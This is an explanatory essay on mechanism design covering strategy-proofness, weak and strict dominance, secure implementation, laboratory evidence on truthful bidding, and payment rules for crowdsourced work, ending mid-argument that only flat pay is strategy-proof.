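# Strategy-proofness, weakly dominant truth-telling and strongly truthful mechanisms for crowdsourcing

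## What strategy-proofness asks of a mechanism

A rule for making collective decisions is strategy-proof when no participant can gain by misreporting what she knows or wants, whatever the others report. She therefore does not need to guess what the others will do before deciding what to report. The idea belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economic theory concerned with designing auctions, elections and markets for people who pursue their own ends and hold private information. An auctioneer cannot observe what a bidder would really pay, and an election official cannot tell a sincere ballot from a tactical one. Crowdsourcing, the practice of paying many strangers online for small tasks, raises a related problem, since a company that wants photographs labelled cannot check what each worker saw.

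### The parts of a mechanism

A mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports into an outcome and payments. In an auction of one painting, for example, each bidder has private information, which economists call her type. Here, her type is the most she would pay for the painting. She reports a bid, which may or may not match her type, and the mechanism determines who gets the painting (the outcome) and what each bidder pays. Her utility is the value she places on the outcome minus her payment. Nisan calls such preferences quasilinear in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*. This form of utility requires that a unit of money be worth the same to her whatever the outcome. When the participant receives money, as in paid work, the payment is negative.

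A strategy is a plan that specifies what a participant reports for every type she might have. Bidding half of one's value is a strategy, and so is always bidding 5.

An expected payment is the average of the possible payments, each weighted by its probability. A rule that pays a worker 10 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise has an expected payment of 3.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, such that no participant can do better by changing only her own. A game may have several equilibria, and the definition does not guarantee that people will settle on the one the designer intended.

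A Bayes–Nash equilibrium extends this to participants who do not know one another's private information. Each participant's strategy maximizes her expected payoff, given the others' strategies and what she knows. To calculate that payoff, she needs a probability distribution over the others' types, and in the standard model everyone knows this distribution.

### The inequality

Fix one participant. Let t be her true type, t′ any other type she could claim to have, and r the reports of everybody else. Write f(t, r) for the outcome when she reports t, p(t, r) for what she then pays, and v(t, a) for the value that a person of type t places on outcome a. The mechanism is strategy-proof if

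v(t, f(t, r)) − p(t, r) ≥ v(t, f(t′, r)) − p(t′, r)

for every participant, every true type t, every false report t′ and every set of reports r. The left side is her utility from telling the truth and the right side her utility from the lie. Her true type t appears in the value term on both sides, because a lie changes what she gets and what she pays but has no effect on what she wants.

Strategy-proofness is a strong requirement mainly because the inequality must hold for every r, whether the other reports are honest, mistaken, malicious or random. A participant therefore does not need to predict what the others will report. A weaker requirement is that truth-telling by everyone be a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, which Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, writes as the same inequality taken in expectation over the other participants' types. Truth-telling can then be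 a participant's best choice on average even if a lie would be better in some cases.

Nisan uses "incentive compatible", "strategy-proof" and "truthful" as synonyms for this property. Novikov calls it "dominant-strategy incentive compatible", often shortened to DSIC. This is the most exact name, because a dominant strategy is one that does at least as well as any alternative whatever the others do. "Incentive compatible" on its own is ambiguous, because economists also apply it to the Bayes–Nash version. The inequality only requires the truth to earn at least as much as a lie, so a mechanism in which the two always earn the same also satisfies it.

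The definition covers only mechanisms that ask people for their type outright. Many real mechanisms do not, but the restriction loses little generality because of the revelation principle. Suppose participants have dominant strategies in a procedure with many rounds. The designer can replace it with a direct mechanism that asks participants for their types and plays their dominant strategies for them. Lying to the new mechanism then amounts to playing a different strategy in the old one, which by assumption was no better. Novikov matches this principle with the "fair play principle" that V. N. Burkov formulated in Moscow in 1969, when Soviet and Western researchers worked on the same questions without citing each other.

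### Voting, where the inequality is nearly impossible to satisfy

Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2017) trace discussion of strategic voting back to Pliny the Younger and Ramon Llull, but date its thorough analysis to the work of Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite in the 1970s.

Ten people have voted in an election, two for Ada, four for Ben and four for Cleo. The candidate with the most votes wins, and ties go to Cleo. An eleventh voter likes Ada best and Cleo least. If she votes honestly, Ada has three votes, Ben and Cleo tie on four, and Cleo wins. If she pretends that Ben is her favourite, Ben wins with five. She prefers that result, so she gains by lying and the rule is not strategy-proof.

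Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that a cleverer way of counting would not fix this. Satterthwaite (1974) reached the same result independently in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions*, a discussion paper published as a journal article in 1975. Their theorem covers voting rules that pick a single winner without using chance, let voters rank the candidates in any order, and have at least three possible winners. Every such rule that is strategy-proof is a dictatorship, meaning that there is one voter whose favourite among the possible winners always wins, whatever the other voters prefer.

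Gibbard obtained this from a more general theorem about game forms, which are games without utilities attached to the outcomes. Only a trivial game form can guarantee every player a dominant strategy whatever her utilities are. Demuynck (2026) explains in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* that the voting theorem complements Kenneth Arrow's earlier impossibility theorem, which concerns rules that combine individual rankings into a full collective ranking. Choosing only a winner does not avoid the impossibility, and Nisan derives the voting theorem as a corollary of Arrow's.

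The theorem no longer applies if one of its conditions is dropped. With two candidates, majority voting is strategy-proof, since a voter never gains by voting for the candidate she likes less. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice is also strategy-proof, but it can elect somebody whom nearly everyone dislikes. For mechanisms with payments, the most important change is adding money. A ranking shows that a voter prefers Ada to Ben but not by how much, whereas a sum of money can measure the strength of her preference. Money also lets the designer charge for outcomes.

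### The second-price auction

Nisan first illustrates what payments make possible with an auction that the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. This is the sealed version of the ascending auction, in which a bidder does best to stay in until the price reaches her value. In that auction, the item sells at about the price where the last rival drops out.

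Suppose a painting is worth 10 to a bidder. Her payoff depends on her own bid and her rivals' highest bid.

| Her bid | Highest rival bid is 7 | Highest rival bid is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | loses, earns 0 | loses, earns 0 |
| 10 (the truth) | wins, pays 7, earns 3 | loses, earns 0 |
| 13 | wins, pays 7, earns 3 | wins, pays 12, earns −2 |

Suppose a bidder values a painting at 10 in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the highest rival bid. If that rival bid is 7, bidding 5 loses her the profit of 3 she would have made by bidding 10. Bidding 13 gains her nothing extra in that case, and if the rival bid is 12, she wins and pays 2 more than the painting is worth to her. The honest bid of 10 is never worse than either.

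The same reasoning works for any numbers. Bidding something other than her value changes what she gets or pays only when the highest rival bid lies between her bid and her value. In that case, she misses a profitable purchase if she bid below her value, and pays more than the item is worth to her if she bid above it.

The argument covers a bidder acting alone, but not a ring of bidders who collude. If the only other bidder has a value of 7 and agrees beforehand to bid nothing, the winner pays 0 instead of 7 and the two can share the saving.

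It also supposes that each bidder knows what the item is worth to her, and that nothing the others know would change her mind. Nisan gives bonds as a case where this fails. A bond is worth the same to every buyer, but each has only an estimate of that value. The winner is likely to have estimated too high, so a bidder who submits her estimate will tend to regret it. Most of the standard results do not hold in settings of this kind.

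### Two conditions on prices

The second-price auction is strategy-proof because it meets two conditions. Nisan proves that any mechanism with payments is strategy-proof exactly when it meets them, and one can check them for each participant with the others' reports held fixed.

Under the price condition, each outcome that a participant could bring about has a price for her that may depend on the others' reports but not on her own. Her report can therefore affect her payment only by changing the outcome. This condition is necessary because, if two reports led to the same outcome at different prices, a participant whose true type was the more expensive report would gain by sending the cheaper one.

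The choice condition requires the mechanism to select the outcome that is best for her at those prices, judged by the type she reported, from all the outcomes her reports could bring about. If it selected a worse outcome, she would instead send a report that led to the better one.

Together the conditions are also sufficient. The others' reports determine a menu of outcomes and their prices. An honest report gets her the best item on the menu, and a false report gets her an item from the same menu, which cannot be better. When the bidder with value 10 faces a rival bid of 7, she can have the painting for 7 or nothing for 0, and the painting leaves her better off by 3. If the rival bid is 12, the painting costs 12 and she is better off with nothing.

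Menus are useful even where no money changes hands. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, study procedures that assign applicants to institutions such as schools. Such a procedure is strategy-proof if and only if each applicant always receives her favourite institution from a menu that depends only on the other applicants' reports. They propose explaining the rules to applicants this way because one sentence is then enough to show why honesty is best. An applicant's report cannot change her menu, and an honest report gets her the institution she likes best on it.

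The two conditions can fail separately. If the seller gives the painting for free to whoever claims the highest value, every outcome has a price of zero, so the price condition holds. But a bidder with value 10 who faces a claim of 12 gets nothing if she is truthful, whereas she could get the painting and gain 10 by claiming 13.

Payments that meet both conditions exist well beyond auctions. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms choose the outcome with the greatest total reported value, and in the best-known version each participant pays for the loss that her presence causes the others. Suppose a village will build a bridge costing 30 if its three households value it at more than 30 in total, and they report 12, 10 and 14. The total is 36, so the village builds. The household with value 12 pays the amount by which the other two fall short of the cost, 30 − 24 = 6. The others likewise pay 4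 and 8. No household can lower its own charge by understating its value, unless it stops the bridge altogether. But the three payments add up to only 18, leaving 12 of the cost uncovered. Nisan shows that no strategy-proof mechanism can recover the whole cost if it builds exactly when the total value exceeds the cost and leaves no household worse off for taking part.

The ordinary sealed-bid auction, in which the winner pays her own bid, does not satisfy the price condition. Against a rival bid of 7, our bidder wins whether she bids 8 or 10, but she pays 8 in the first case and 10 in the second. Bidding her true value of 10 earns her 10 − 10 = 0, while bidding 8 earns her 10 − 8 = 2. One such case is enough to violate the inequality.

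This auction does have a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. Suppose there are two bidders, each with a value drawn evenly from the range 0 to 20, and the rival always bids half of his value. His bids are then spread evenly over 0 to 10, so if our bidder, whose value is 10, bids x, she wins with probability x/10 and gains 10 − x if she wins. Her expected gain, x(10 − x)/10, is greatest at x = 5, where it equals 2.5. So she should bid half of her value, and if she does this whatever her value is, he should do the same. The painting still goes to whoever values it more, and the seller collects about 6.67 on average, the same as in the second-price auction.

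A bidder now has to know more. If she expected the rival's bids to spread evenly over 0 to 4 instead, a bid just above 4 would always win and earn her almost 6, while a bid of 5 would earn her nearly 1 less. Her best bid depends on her beliefs about the rival, and a mistake in those beliefs costs her money, whereas in the second-price auction she can bid 10 without any beliefs about the rival.

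## Weak and strict dominance, and why the difference matters

In a strategy-proof mechanism, an honest report never does worse than a false one, but it may never do better. The strength of the incentive to be honest depends on how often honesty does better and by how much. Game theorists distinguish three grades of dominance.

### Three grades of dominance

*Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026) studies an employer with two workers and two jobs, one delicate and one routine. Only each worker knows whether she is an expert or a beginner, so the employer asks both. Workers who give the same answer share the two jobs equally, for high pay if both say "expert" and for low pay if both say "beginner". If their answers differ, the self-declared expert does the delicate job for high pay and the other does the routine job for low pay.

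Beginners like high pay but find delicate work costly, and in this example the two effects cancel exactly. A beginner's payoffs are as follows.

| A beginner reports | Other worker reports "beginner" | Other worker reports "expert" |
|---|---|---|
| "Beginner" (the truth) | 2 | 4 |
| "Expert" (a lie) | 2 | 4 |

Telling the truth is very weakly dominant for her. A very weakly dominant strategy is one that is never worse than any alternative, though it may tie with one in every case.

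An expert in the same mechanism has different tastes, and for her the truth wins everywhere.

| An expert reports | Other worker reports "beginner" | Other worker reports "expert" |
|---|---|---|
| "Expert" (the truth) | 2 | 4 |
| "Beginner" (a lie) | 1 | 0 |

Here truth-telling is strictly dominant, meaning it is better than every alternative in every case. Some authors call this "strongly dominant."

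Weak dominance lies between the two. A weakly dominant strategy is never worse than any alternative, and for each alternative there is at least one case in which the dominant strategy is better. Honest bidding in a second-price auction is weakly dominant. The next table shows the payoffs of a bidder who values a painting at 10 and considers bidding 6 instead.

| Her bid | Highest rival bid is 5 | Highest rival bid is 8 |
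|---|---|---|
| 10 (the truth) | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 |

The two bids tie if the rival bids 5, and the honest bid does better if the rival bids 8. Every other false bid also does worse than the honest bid in some case. But honest bidding is not strictly dominant, because every false bid ties with it in some case. If the rival bids 50, for instance, any bid below 50 earns her nothing.

Strategy-proofness allows ties, so it requires only very weak dominance, and the beginner's permanent tie qualifies. A rule that ignores the bids and gives the painting to a random bidder is also strategy-proof, because no bid affects the outcome and the honest bid therefore ties with all the others.

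Authors name these grades differently. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, calls a strategy weakly dominant if it is never worse than any alternative, which is the definition of very weak dominance above.

In research on paying crowd workers, a payment rule is called strongly truthful if workers earn more in expectation when they all tell the truth than under any other joint behaviour. The only exception is that they earn the same if they all relabel the answers in the same way, for instance by swapping "yes" and "no". This does not make truth-telling a strongly dominant strategy, which would have to be best for each worker however the others behave. Under a strongly truthful rule, a worker may do better to lie if her colleagues are lying. If they have all swapped "yes" and "no" and her pay depends on agreeing with them, she does better by swapping too.

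### What ties permit

Suppose Ruth values a painting at 10 and Paul values it at 6. In a second-price auction, Ruth bids 0 and Paul bids 20. Paul wins, pays 0 and earns 6, and no other bid would earn him more. To win, Ruth would have to bid more than 20 and pay 20 for something worth 10 to her, so she cannot do better than earning nothing. The two bids are a Nash equilibrium, and the painting goes to the person who values it less.

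Both lies can be part of an equilibrium because each earns the same as the truth would, given the other person's bid. Ruth earns nothing against a bid of 20 whether she bids 0 or 10. Paul earns 6 against a bid of 0 whether he bids 20 or 6. In every Nash equilibrium of a strategy-proof mechanism, each participant's report earns exactly what the truth would, because strategy-proofness makes the truth at least as good as the report and equilibrium makes the report at least as good as the truth. If truth-telling is strictly dominant, any lie earns less than the truth, so truth-telling is the only equilibrium.

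In this auction, if Paul bids at least 10 and Ruth bids at most 6, their bids form an equilibrium in which the wrong bidder wins. In *セキュア遂行* ("Secure implementation"), Saijo and Yamato (2007) draw the set of equilibria for the second-price auction and find it extremely large.

Bidding 10 is safer for Ruth than bidding 0, since it costs her nothing against Paul's 20 and would win if he bid less than 10. But if Paul has bid 20 many times in a row, she has lost nothing by bidding 0, so her experience gives her no reason to return to 10. A similar worry applies to crowd workers who all settle on the same uninformative answer.

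The employer with two workers is worse off. If both workers are beginners, each gets 2 when both tell the truth and 4 when both claim to be experts. Claiming expertise is also a very weakly dominant strategy for a beginner, because it always gives the same payoff as telling the truth. The mechanism therefore has a second equilibrium in dominant strategies, which the workers prefer. In that equilibrium, the employer pays high wages to beginners and gives them delicate work.

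Brown, Park and Velez show that the employer cannot avoid this with a cleverer procedure, a result they credit to a 1985 paper by Rafael Repullo. Suppose some other procedure has an equilibrium that gives the employer what she wants, whatever the workers know about each other. That equilibrium specifies how beginners and experts behave. A beginner who behaves like an expert gets the expert's assignment, which is worth exactly as much to her as the beginner's. Behaving like a beginner was already a best response, so behaving like an expert is one too. The new procedure therefore also has an equilibrium in which both workers behave like experts.

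### Secure implementation

In *Secure implementation*, Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) made three criticisms of strategy-proofness. Truth-telling may not be the only dominant strategy, and participants who choose another one can produce the wrong outcome, as when two beginners claim to be experts. Many strategy-proof mechanisms also have Nash equilibria that lead to the wrong outcome, even when truth-telling is the only dominant strategy, as in the auction between Ruth and Paul. Finally, laboratory subjects often fail to tell the truth even when truth-telling is a dominant strategy.

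Their remedy is a stronger requirement called secure implementation. For every combination of true preferences, the mechanism must have a dominant-strategy equilibrium that produces the right outcome, and all its Nash equilibria must produce the right outcome too. The participants' sophistication then matters less, because those who look for a dominant strategy can find one, and those who only respond to what the others are doing cannot settle on a wrong outcome. The designer also doesn't need to know what the participants believe about one another.

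Saijo and colleagues proved that secure implementation is possible exactly when the goal satisfies strategy-proofness and a condition they call the rectangular property. For two people, the property requires that if both lie and neither would gain by switching to the truth while the other keeps lying, the lies produce the same outcome as if both had told the truth. The name comes from a diagram with one person's report on each axis, where the pair of lies and the pair of truths are opposite corners of a rectangle.

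The property is necessary because of ties. If two participants both lie and neither would gain by switching to the truth while the other keeps lying, then the pair of lies is a Nash equilibrium. This is because strategy-proofness makes the truth a best response to the other's lie, so a lie that does equally well is also a best response. Since every Nash equilibrium must produce the right outcome, the lies must produce the same outcome as the truth.

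The rectangular property and strategy-proofness together are also sufficient for secure implementation. In any equilibrium of a strategy-proof mechanism, each person's report gives them the same payoff as the truth would, and the rectangular property then guarantees the right outcome. So whenever secure implementation is possible, a direct mechanism, which asks people for their types, can achieve it.

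The second-price auction fails the test. If Ruth bids 0 and Paul bids 20, neither would gain or lose by switching alone to an honest bid, 10 for Ruth and 6 for Paul. But Paul gets the painting, whereas Ruth gets it when both bid honestly. The auction also lacks non-bossiness, a simpler property that secure implementation requires, under which nobody can change the outcome without changing her own utility. If both bid honestly and Paul then raises his bid from 6 to 8, he still earns nothing, but Ruth pays 2 more.

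Some mechanisms pass. Suppose two people share a room and must choose its temperature, and each dislikes a temperature by the square of its distance from her favourite. The mechanism sets the temperature to the average of the two reported favourites. It then charges each person the square of the difference between that average and the other person's report. If her true favourite is t, she reports r and the other person reports s, her payoff is

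−((r + s)/2 − t)² − ((r + s)/2 − s)² = −[(r − t)² + (s − t)²]/2.

Only the first term on the right depends on her own report, and it is greatest at r = t. A report that is wrong by 2 degrees lowers her payoff by 2, whatever the other person reports. Truth-telling is strictly dominant, so no other equilibrium exists. This is a Groves mechanism, a family that includes the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms.

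But secure implementation is very restrictive. Saijo and colleagues show that if voters choose a point on a line without payments, and each voter likes points less the further they are from her favourite, any securely implementable rule is either dictatorial or inefficient. For a yes-or-no decision such as building a bridge, some non-dictatorial rules are securely implementable, but none always picks the option with the greatest total value. Saporiti explains that voting rules are hard to implement securely because voters who cannot change the result can vote any way in a Nash equilibrium. If three voters all prefer Ada to Ben but vote for Ben, none of them can elect Ada by changing only her own vote, so this is an equilibrium.

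Bochet and Tumennasan (2016), in *Prevalence of Truthtelling and Implementation*, object that voters could escape an equilibrium of this kind by talking to each other. Two of the three could agree to go back to Ada, and both would gain. They therefore require the right outcome only in strong Nash equilibria, those from which no group can profitably deviate together. When participants have strict preferences over what they get, any strategy-proof and non-bossy rule meets this weaker requirement, and some group can always break a bad equilibrium by returning to the truth. Parents who discuss school applications before submitting them can coordinate in this way.

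The argument helps less with the auction, which is bossy. If Ruth and Paul both returned to honest bids, Ruth would win and earn 4, but Paul would lose the 6 he earns now. He would have no reason to agree unless she paid him, and a strategy-proof auction doesn't include such a payment.

### Truth-telling in the laboratory

John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin published the classic experiment on second-price auctions in 1987. They told each subject what the item was worth to her, so they could compare every bid with the honest one. Subjects kept bidding above their values in the sealed-bid version, but they quickly learned to stop close to their values when a clock raised the price and they chose when to leave. Kagel and Levin returned to the sealed-bid auction in 1993 and found that only about 27% of bids equalled the bidder's value, according to *A strategy-proof mechanism should be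 announced to be strategy-proof* (Masuda, Sakai and colleagues, 2019). Experience with real auctions does not seem to solve the problem. In a 2012 experiment with experienced eBay bidders, about four in five still did not bid their values.

Overbidding usually gives a bidder the same result as bidding honestly. It hurts her only when the highest rival bid falls between her value and her bid, so experience gives her little reason to correct the mistake.

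Masuda and colleagues tested whether telling people that honesty is best would lead them to bid more honestly. Three bidders competed for two identical items over 25 rounds in a multi-unit Vickrey auction. Before bidding, one group heard that they could maximize their earnings by bidding their values, whatever the others bid. About 20% of bids were honest without this advice and 47% with it. Overbidding fell from 63% of bids to 45%, and underbidding from 16% to about 8%.

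To check whether subjects were trying to please the experimenters, the researchers gave the same advice in an auction where winners pay their own bids, which makes the advice wrong. Honest bidding rose by only about 3 percentage points, so the advice seems to have worked in the Vickrey auction because it was true and subjects could see why. Most subjects had understood the rules before they heard the advice, since over 60% in the Vickrey auction scored full marks on a 17-question quiz, but they had missed what the rules implied. Even after subjects heard the right answer, more than half of the bids were still wrong.

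*Secure Implementation Experiments* (Cason, Saijo and colleagues, 2006) compared two strategy-proof mechanisms, only one of them secure, to find out whether bad equilibria matter in practice. The insecure one was the pivotal mechanism, which charges a participant only if her report changes the decision. Each pair used it to decide on a yes-or-no project worth −6 to one person and 8 to the other, so they should have gone ahead with it. The secure one was the Groves mechanism for choosing a level, as in the room temperature example, and the two people's favourite levels were 12 and 17.

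Saijo and Yamato report that each mechanism had two sessions of 20 subjects, one in Tokyo in 1998 and one at Purdue University in 2003. Subjects met a new partner in every round, for eight rounds in Tokyo and ten at Purdue, which made 180 pairs for each mechanism. To give the mechanism its best chance, the designers did not show subjects the rules, only a table of what they would earn for every combination of their own number and their partner's. In an earlier experiment with the pivotal mechanism, just under 20% of subjects told the truth when they knew only the rules, and nearly half did when they also saw a payoff table.

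Under the pivotal mechanism, 327 of the 625 possible combinations of numbers were Nash equilibria, and the project did not go ahead in 165 of these. Both people chose dominant strategies in 90 of the 180 pairs (50%). The Groves mechanism had a single equilibrium, and both people chose dominant strategies in 146 pairs (81%). No other combination occurred more than three times under that mechanism.

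The pivotal mechanism produced the right decision in 150 of 180 pairs, although only half had played dominant strategies. Of the 90 pairs that had not, 60 were in other equilibria where the project rightly went ahead, one was in a bad equilibrium, and 29 were not in equilibrium. The project failed in all 29. Bochet and Tumennasan describe subjects as getting stuck in bad equilibria, but these counts do not support that.

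A simpler explanation is that mistakes under the Groves mechanism cost money. A false report earned less than a true one whatever the partner did, except for ties caused by rounding when the report was one step away from the truth. Under the pivotal mechanism, many false reports cost nothing. For example, if the partner with the value of 8 chose 12, one of her two dominant choices, the other person earned 210 from any number between 16 and 25, although only 16 and 17 were dominant. The two treatments differed in both the number of equilibria and the cost of a mistake, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

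### Making the dominant strategy obvious

Li proposed a different explanation for the overbidding. In theory, the sealed-bid auction and the clock auction pose the same problem. But to see that an honest sealed bid is dominant, a bidder must consider each possible rival bid in turn and compare what her own possible bids would earn against it. Li calls this contingent reasoning and argues that many people cannot do it reliably.

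A strategy is obviously dominant if its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of any alternative strategy. The comparison covers only outcomes that can follow the first moment at which the two strategies would lead the participant to act differently. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if it has an equilibrium in obviously dominant strategies. Obvious dominance is harder to satisfy than ordinary dominance because it compares a best case with a worst case even when the two could never arise from the same behaviour by the other participants.

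In the clock auction, a bidder with a value of 10 passes this test by staying until the price reaches 10. If she leaves when the price is 7, she gets 0 for certain, while if she plans to stay until 10, the worst she can get is also 0. Once the price is above 10, leaving guarantees her 0, and she can get at most 0 by staying, and only if she doesn't win.

A sealed bid of 10 fails the test. If she bids 11 instead, the best case is that all her rivals bid close to 0 and she earns nearly 10. If she bids 10, the worst case is that she loses and earns 0. A bidder who reasons case by case sees that this comparison is misleading, because either bid would win against rivals who bid close to 0. A bidder who cannot reason this way knows only that bidding 11 might earn her nearly 10 and bidding 10 might earn her nothing.

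Li proved that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a person who cannot reason contingently can recognize it as dominant. Li also proved that obviously strategy-proof mechanisms can achieve exactly the outcomes that an organizer can achieve when each participant can hold her only to promises that the participant could catch her breaking. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, for example, the seller could invent a second-highest bid, and the winner would never find out.

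Requiring obvious strategy-proofness narrows the choice of mechanisms. When the only outcomes are who gets served and what they pay, every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is essentially a generalized clock auction. Top Trading Cycles, a well-known strategy-proof procedure in which owners of goods such as houses swap them in rings, has no obviously strategy-proof version for three or more people.

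Li tested the idea on three pairs of mechanisms. Each pair had an obviously strategy-proof version and an ordinary strategy-proof version that should lead to the same result. The first pair was the clock auction and the sealed-bid second-price auction. The second added a random surcharge to both auctions so that neither would be familiar. In the third, subjects either chose prizes in turn or submitted a ranked list in advance. In all three pairs, subjects played the dominant strategy significantly more often in the obvious version, and the gap remained after they had played each mechanism five times and seen the results.

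### Which feature of the clock does the work

In a clock auction, unlike a sealed-bid auction, bidders watch a price rise, decide live whether to stay in, and see rivals drop out. Li's theory attributes the clock auction's advantage to the live decisions. In *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch describe an experiment that introduced the three features separately.

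They replicated Li's two auctions and added three formats in between. In the first, bidders submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock run, exiting automatically when it reached their bids, but did not see how many rivals remained. The second was the same but showed them how many rivals remained. In the third, they bid live on the clock without seeing how many rivals remained. Each format had 66 to 72 participants, who bid in groups of four for money prizes of up to €130. They played ten ordinary auctions and then ten with a random surcharge of up to €3.

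The original two formats gave almost exactly Li's results. After about three rounds, bids in the clock auction were much closer to bidders' values than sealed bids were. About half of that improvement appeared when bidders submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock. Letting them bid live added 12%, which was not statistically significant, and showing them when rivals left added almost 40%. In theory, seeing rivals leave should not matter, because a bidder who knows her own value learns nothing useful from it.

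Li's theory fit the first rounds better. Bidders in every format bid far below their values, but significantly less so in the two live formats. This advantage was no larger than the gain from a round or two of practice. In round two, bidders who had made sealed bids and watched the clock were closer to their values than the live bidders had been in round one. In the auctions with a surcharge, live bidding gave no advantage even at the start, though by then the subjects had played ten ordinary auctions.

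Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch conclude that people do not look for a dominant strategy, even one that is obvious in theory, but discover it from feedback. How the feedback is presented affects how fast they learn. Their statistical model of the bids suggests that people soon recognize underbidding as a mistake but do not recognize overbidding as one. A rising clock leads people to consider prices one by one from the bottom up, which keeps their bids lower. If this is right, a designer can keep sealed bids and replay the result on a clock, which is much easier to arrange for a global online marketplace than having all the bidders present at once.

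### Beyond auctions

The same pattern appears in a problem where the mechanism charges no money. In *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) had pairs of subjects divide 20 units of a good. Each subject had an ideal amount and lost a point for every unit above or below it. Under the uniform rule, each gets 10 if both want more than 10 or both want less. If one wants more than 10 and the other less, the person whose ideal is nearer to 10 gets exactly that amount and the other gets the rest. For example, if two teaching assistants divide 20 hours of tutoring and their ideals are 17 and 5 hours, they get 15 and 5.

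This rule is strategy-proof, and the researchers compared four ways of running it with 160 subjects. When both subjects reported their ideals at the same time, they reached the right division in about half of the cases, often with reports that were not dominant strategies. Results were modestly better when one reported after seeing the other's report. They were best when both could adjust their reports for a while and see the division that the current reports would produce, although only the final reports counted.

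The obviously strategy-proof version did no better than the simultaneous one. Both subjects started with 10 units, and the shares moved one unit at a time, in directions the subjects had chosen, until somebody stopped. At each decision, subjects chose the dominant action more often than in the other versions, but they had to make several decisions, and one mistake could spoil the outcome. This version also removed many of the equilibria in which false reports still produce the right division. Those equilibria had helped subjects in the simultaneous version, where they knew each other's ideals and could respond to them.

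When telling the truth and lying earn the same, motives other than money can decide which one people choose. Brown, Park and Velez cite an analysis of 90 papers on experiments in which people report a private die roll and are paid more for some numbers than for others. Across about 40,000 subjects in 47 countries, people gave up roughly three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Brown, Park and Velez used the two workers to test whether a mechanism can exploit this reluctance to lie. They recruited 159 subjects in Texas and added a third player, whom a lie would hurt. This player made no decisions and earned 5 if the mechanism identified both workers correctly, 3 if it identified one and 1 if it identified neither.

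Some subjects had to type "I am an expert" or "I am a beginner", while others chose between "Option A" and "Option B" with the same payoffs. In some sessions the workers could also decline to answer. If the other worker declined, a beginner earned 4 by telling the truth and 2 by claiming to be an expert. The option to decline thus broke the permanent tie and made truth-telling weakly dominant rather than very weakly dominant.

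Subjects told the truth more often when the wording made the false report an explicit lie, and the third player earned more. Strengthening the dominance had a smaller effect than changing the wording.

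## Why strategy-proofness does not carry over to crowdsourced answers

In a second-price auction where the price is 8, a bidder who values the painting at 10 wants to buy it, and a bidder who values it at 6 does not. Strategy-proof mechanisms rely on such differences in preferences. Workers who answer questions for money also have private information, but it does not change what they want.

### Workers, signals and effort

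Suppose a requester wants to know which of several thousand images are violent, and shows each one to a few workers who cannot talk to each other. The opinion a worker forms by looking carefully at an image is her signal. Looking carefully takes time, so she may instead click "yes" on every image or click at random. The requester pays her by a rule she knows in advance.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) treats effort as all or nothing. A worker either makes an effort and receives a signal, or makes no effort and learns nothing. Two workers who look at the same image tend to see the same thing, so their signals are correlated, and the model assumes that they know how strongly. A worker wants more pay and less effort, but doesn't care which answer the requester believes. This excludes, for example, a diner who misreports the quality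 of a restaurant to send it more customers. The requester has no correct answers to check against, so she can only compare the workers' reports with one another.

### Auctions for workers' costs

Strategy-proofness works well when the requester asks workers what they would charge. *Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (Singer, 2010) studies a buyer who wants to hire as many workers as possible on a fixed budget B. Each worker has a private cost of doing the job and submits a bid. The buyer sorts the bids from lowest to highest and finds the largest k for which the kth bid is at most B/k. The buyer then hires the k lowest bidders and pays each the smaller of B/k and the (k+1)th bid.

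Suppose the budget is 12 and five workers honestly bid their costs of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. The third bid, 3, is below 12/3 = 4, but the fourth bid, 5, is above 12/4 = 3. So the first three workers get the job, and each is paid 4. The worker with a cost of 3 makes a profit of 1. She would make the same profit with any bid up to 4 and lose the job with a higher one. The worker with a cost of 5 could get the job by bidding 3 or less, but she would be paid 3 and lose 2.

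The budget makes this harder than an ordinary auction because it limits the payments, not the costs. Singer shows that the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism can overspend when all the workers have small costs except one, whose cost equals the whole budget. The mechanism then pays each of the others the whole budget. Singer's rule cannot overspend, since k workers get at most B/k each, but it hires fewer people. A buyer who knew the five costs could have hired four workers for 11. Singer proved that the rule always hires at least half as many workers as such a buyer could, and that no strategy-proof rule that keeps to the budget can guarantee more. In markets with very many workers, *Mechanism Design for Crowdsourcing* (2014) raises the guarantee to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, and proves that this too is the limit.

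On real platforms workers come and go, so a requester cannot collect all the bids first. Singer and Mittal (2013), in *Pricing Mechanisms for Crowdsourcing Markets*, calculate a price from the bids of earlier workers and offer it to later ones. A worker's bid cannot change the price she faces, so she has no reason to misstate her cost. *Repeated Descent* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of buyers' goals, no mechanism that must decide as workers arrive can guarantee a fixed fraction of the ideal result, although mechanisms that receive all the bids at once can.

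These auctions work because a worker's utility is her pay minus her cost. At a price of 4, a worker with a cost of 3 wants the job and a worker with a cost of 5 does not. But Singer and Mittal set prices without regard to quality and assume that the requester can already check it, for example with known-answer questions or a majority vote. If the requester asks what a worker saw, no price can separate the workers in this way, because someone who saw a violent image and someone who saw a harmless one would both rather have 5 cents than 4.

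### Only flat pay is strategy-proof

Fix the reports of a worker's peers and call them r. Write p(x, r) for what she earns if she reports x. If she saw "yes", honesty is best only if

p(yes, r) ≥ p(no, r).

If she saw "no", honesty is best only if

p(no, r) ≥ p(yes, r).

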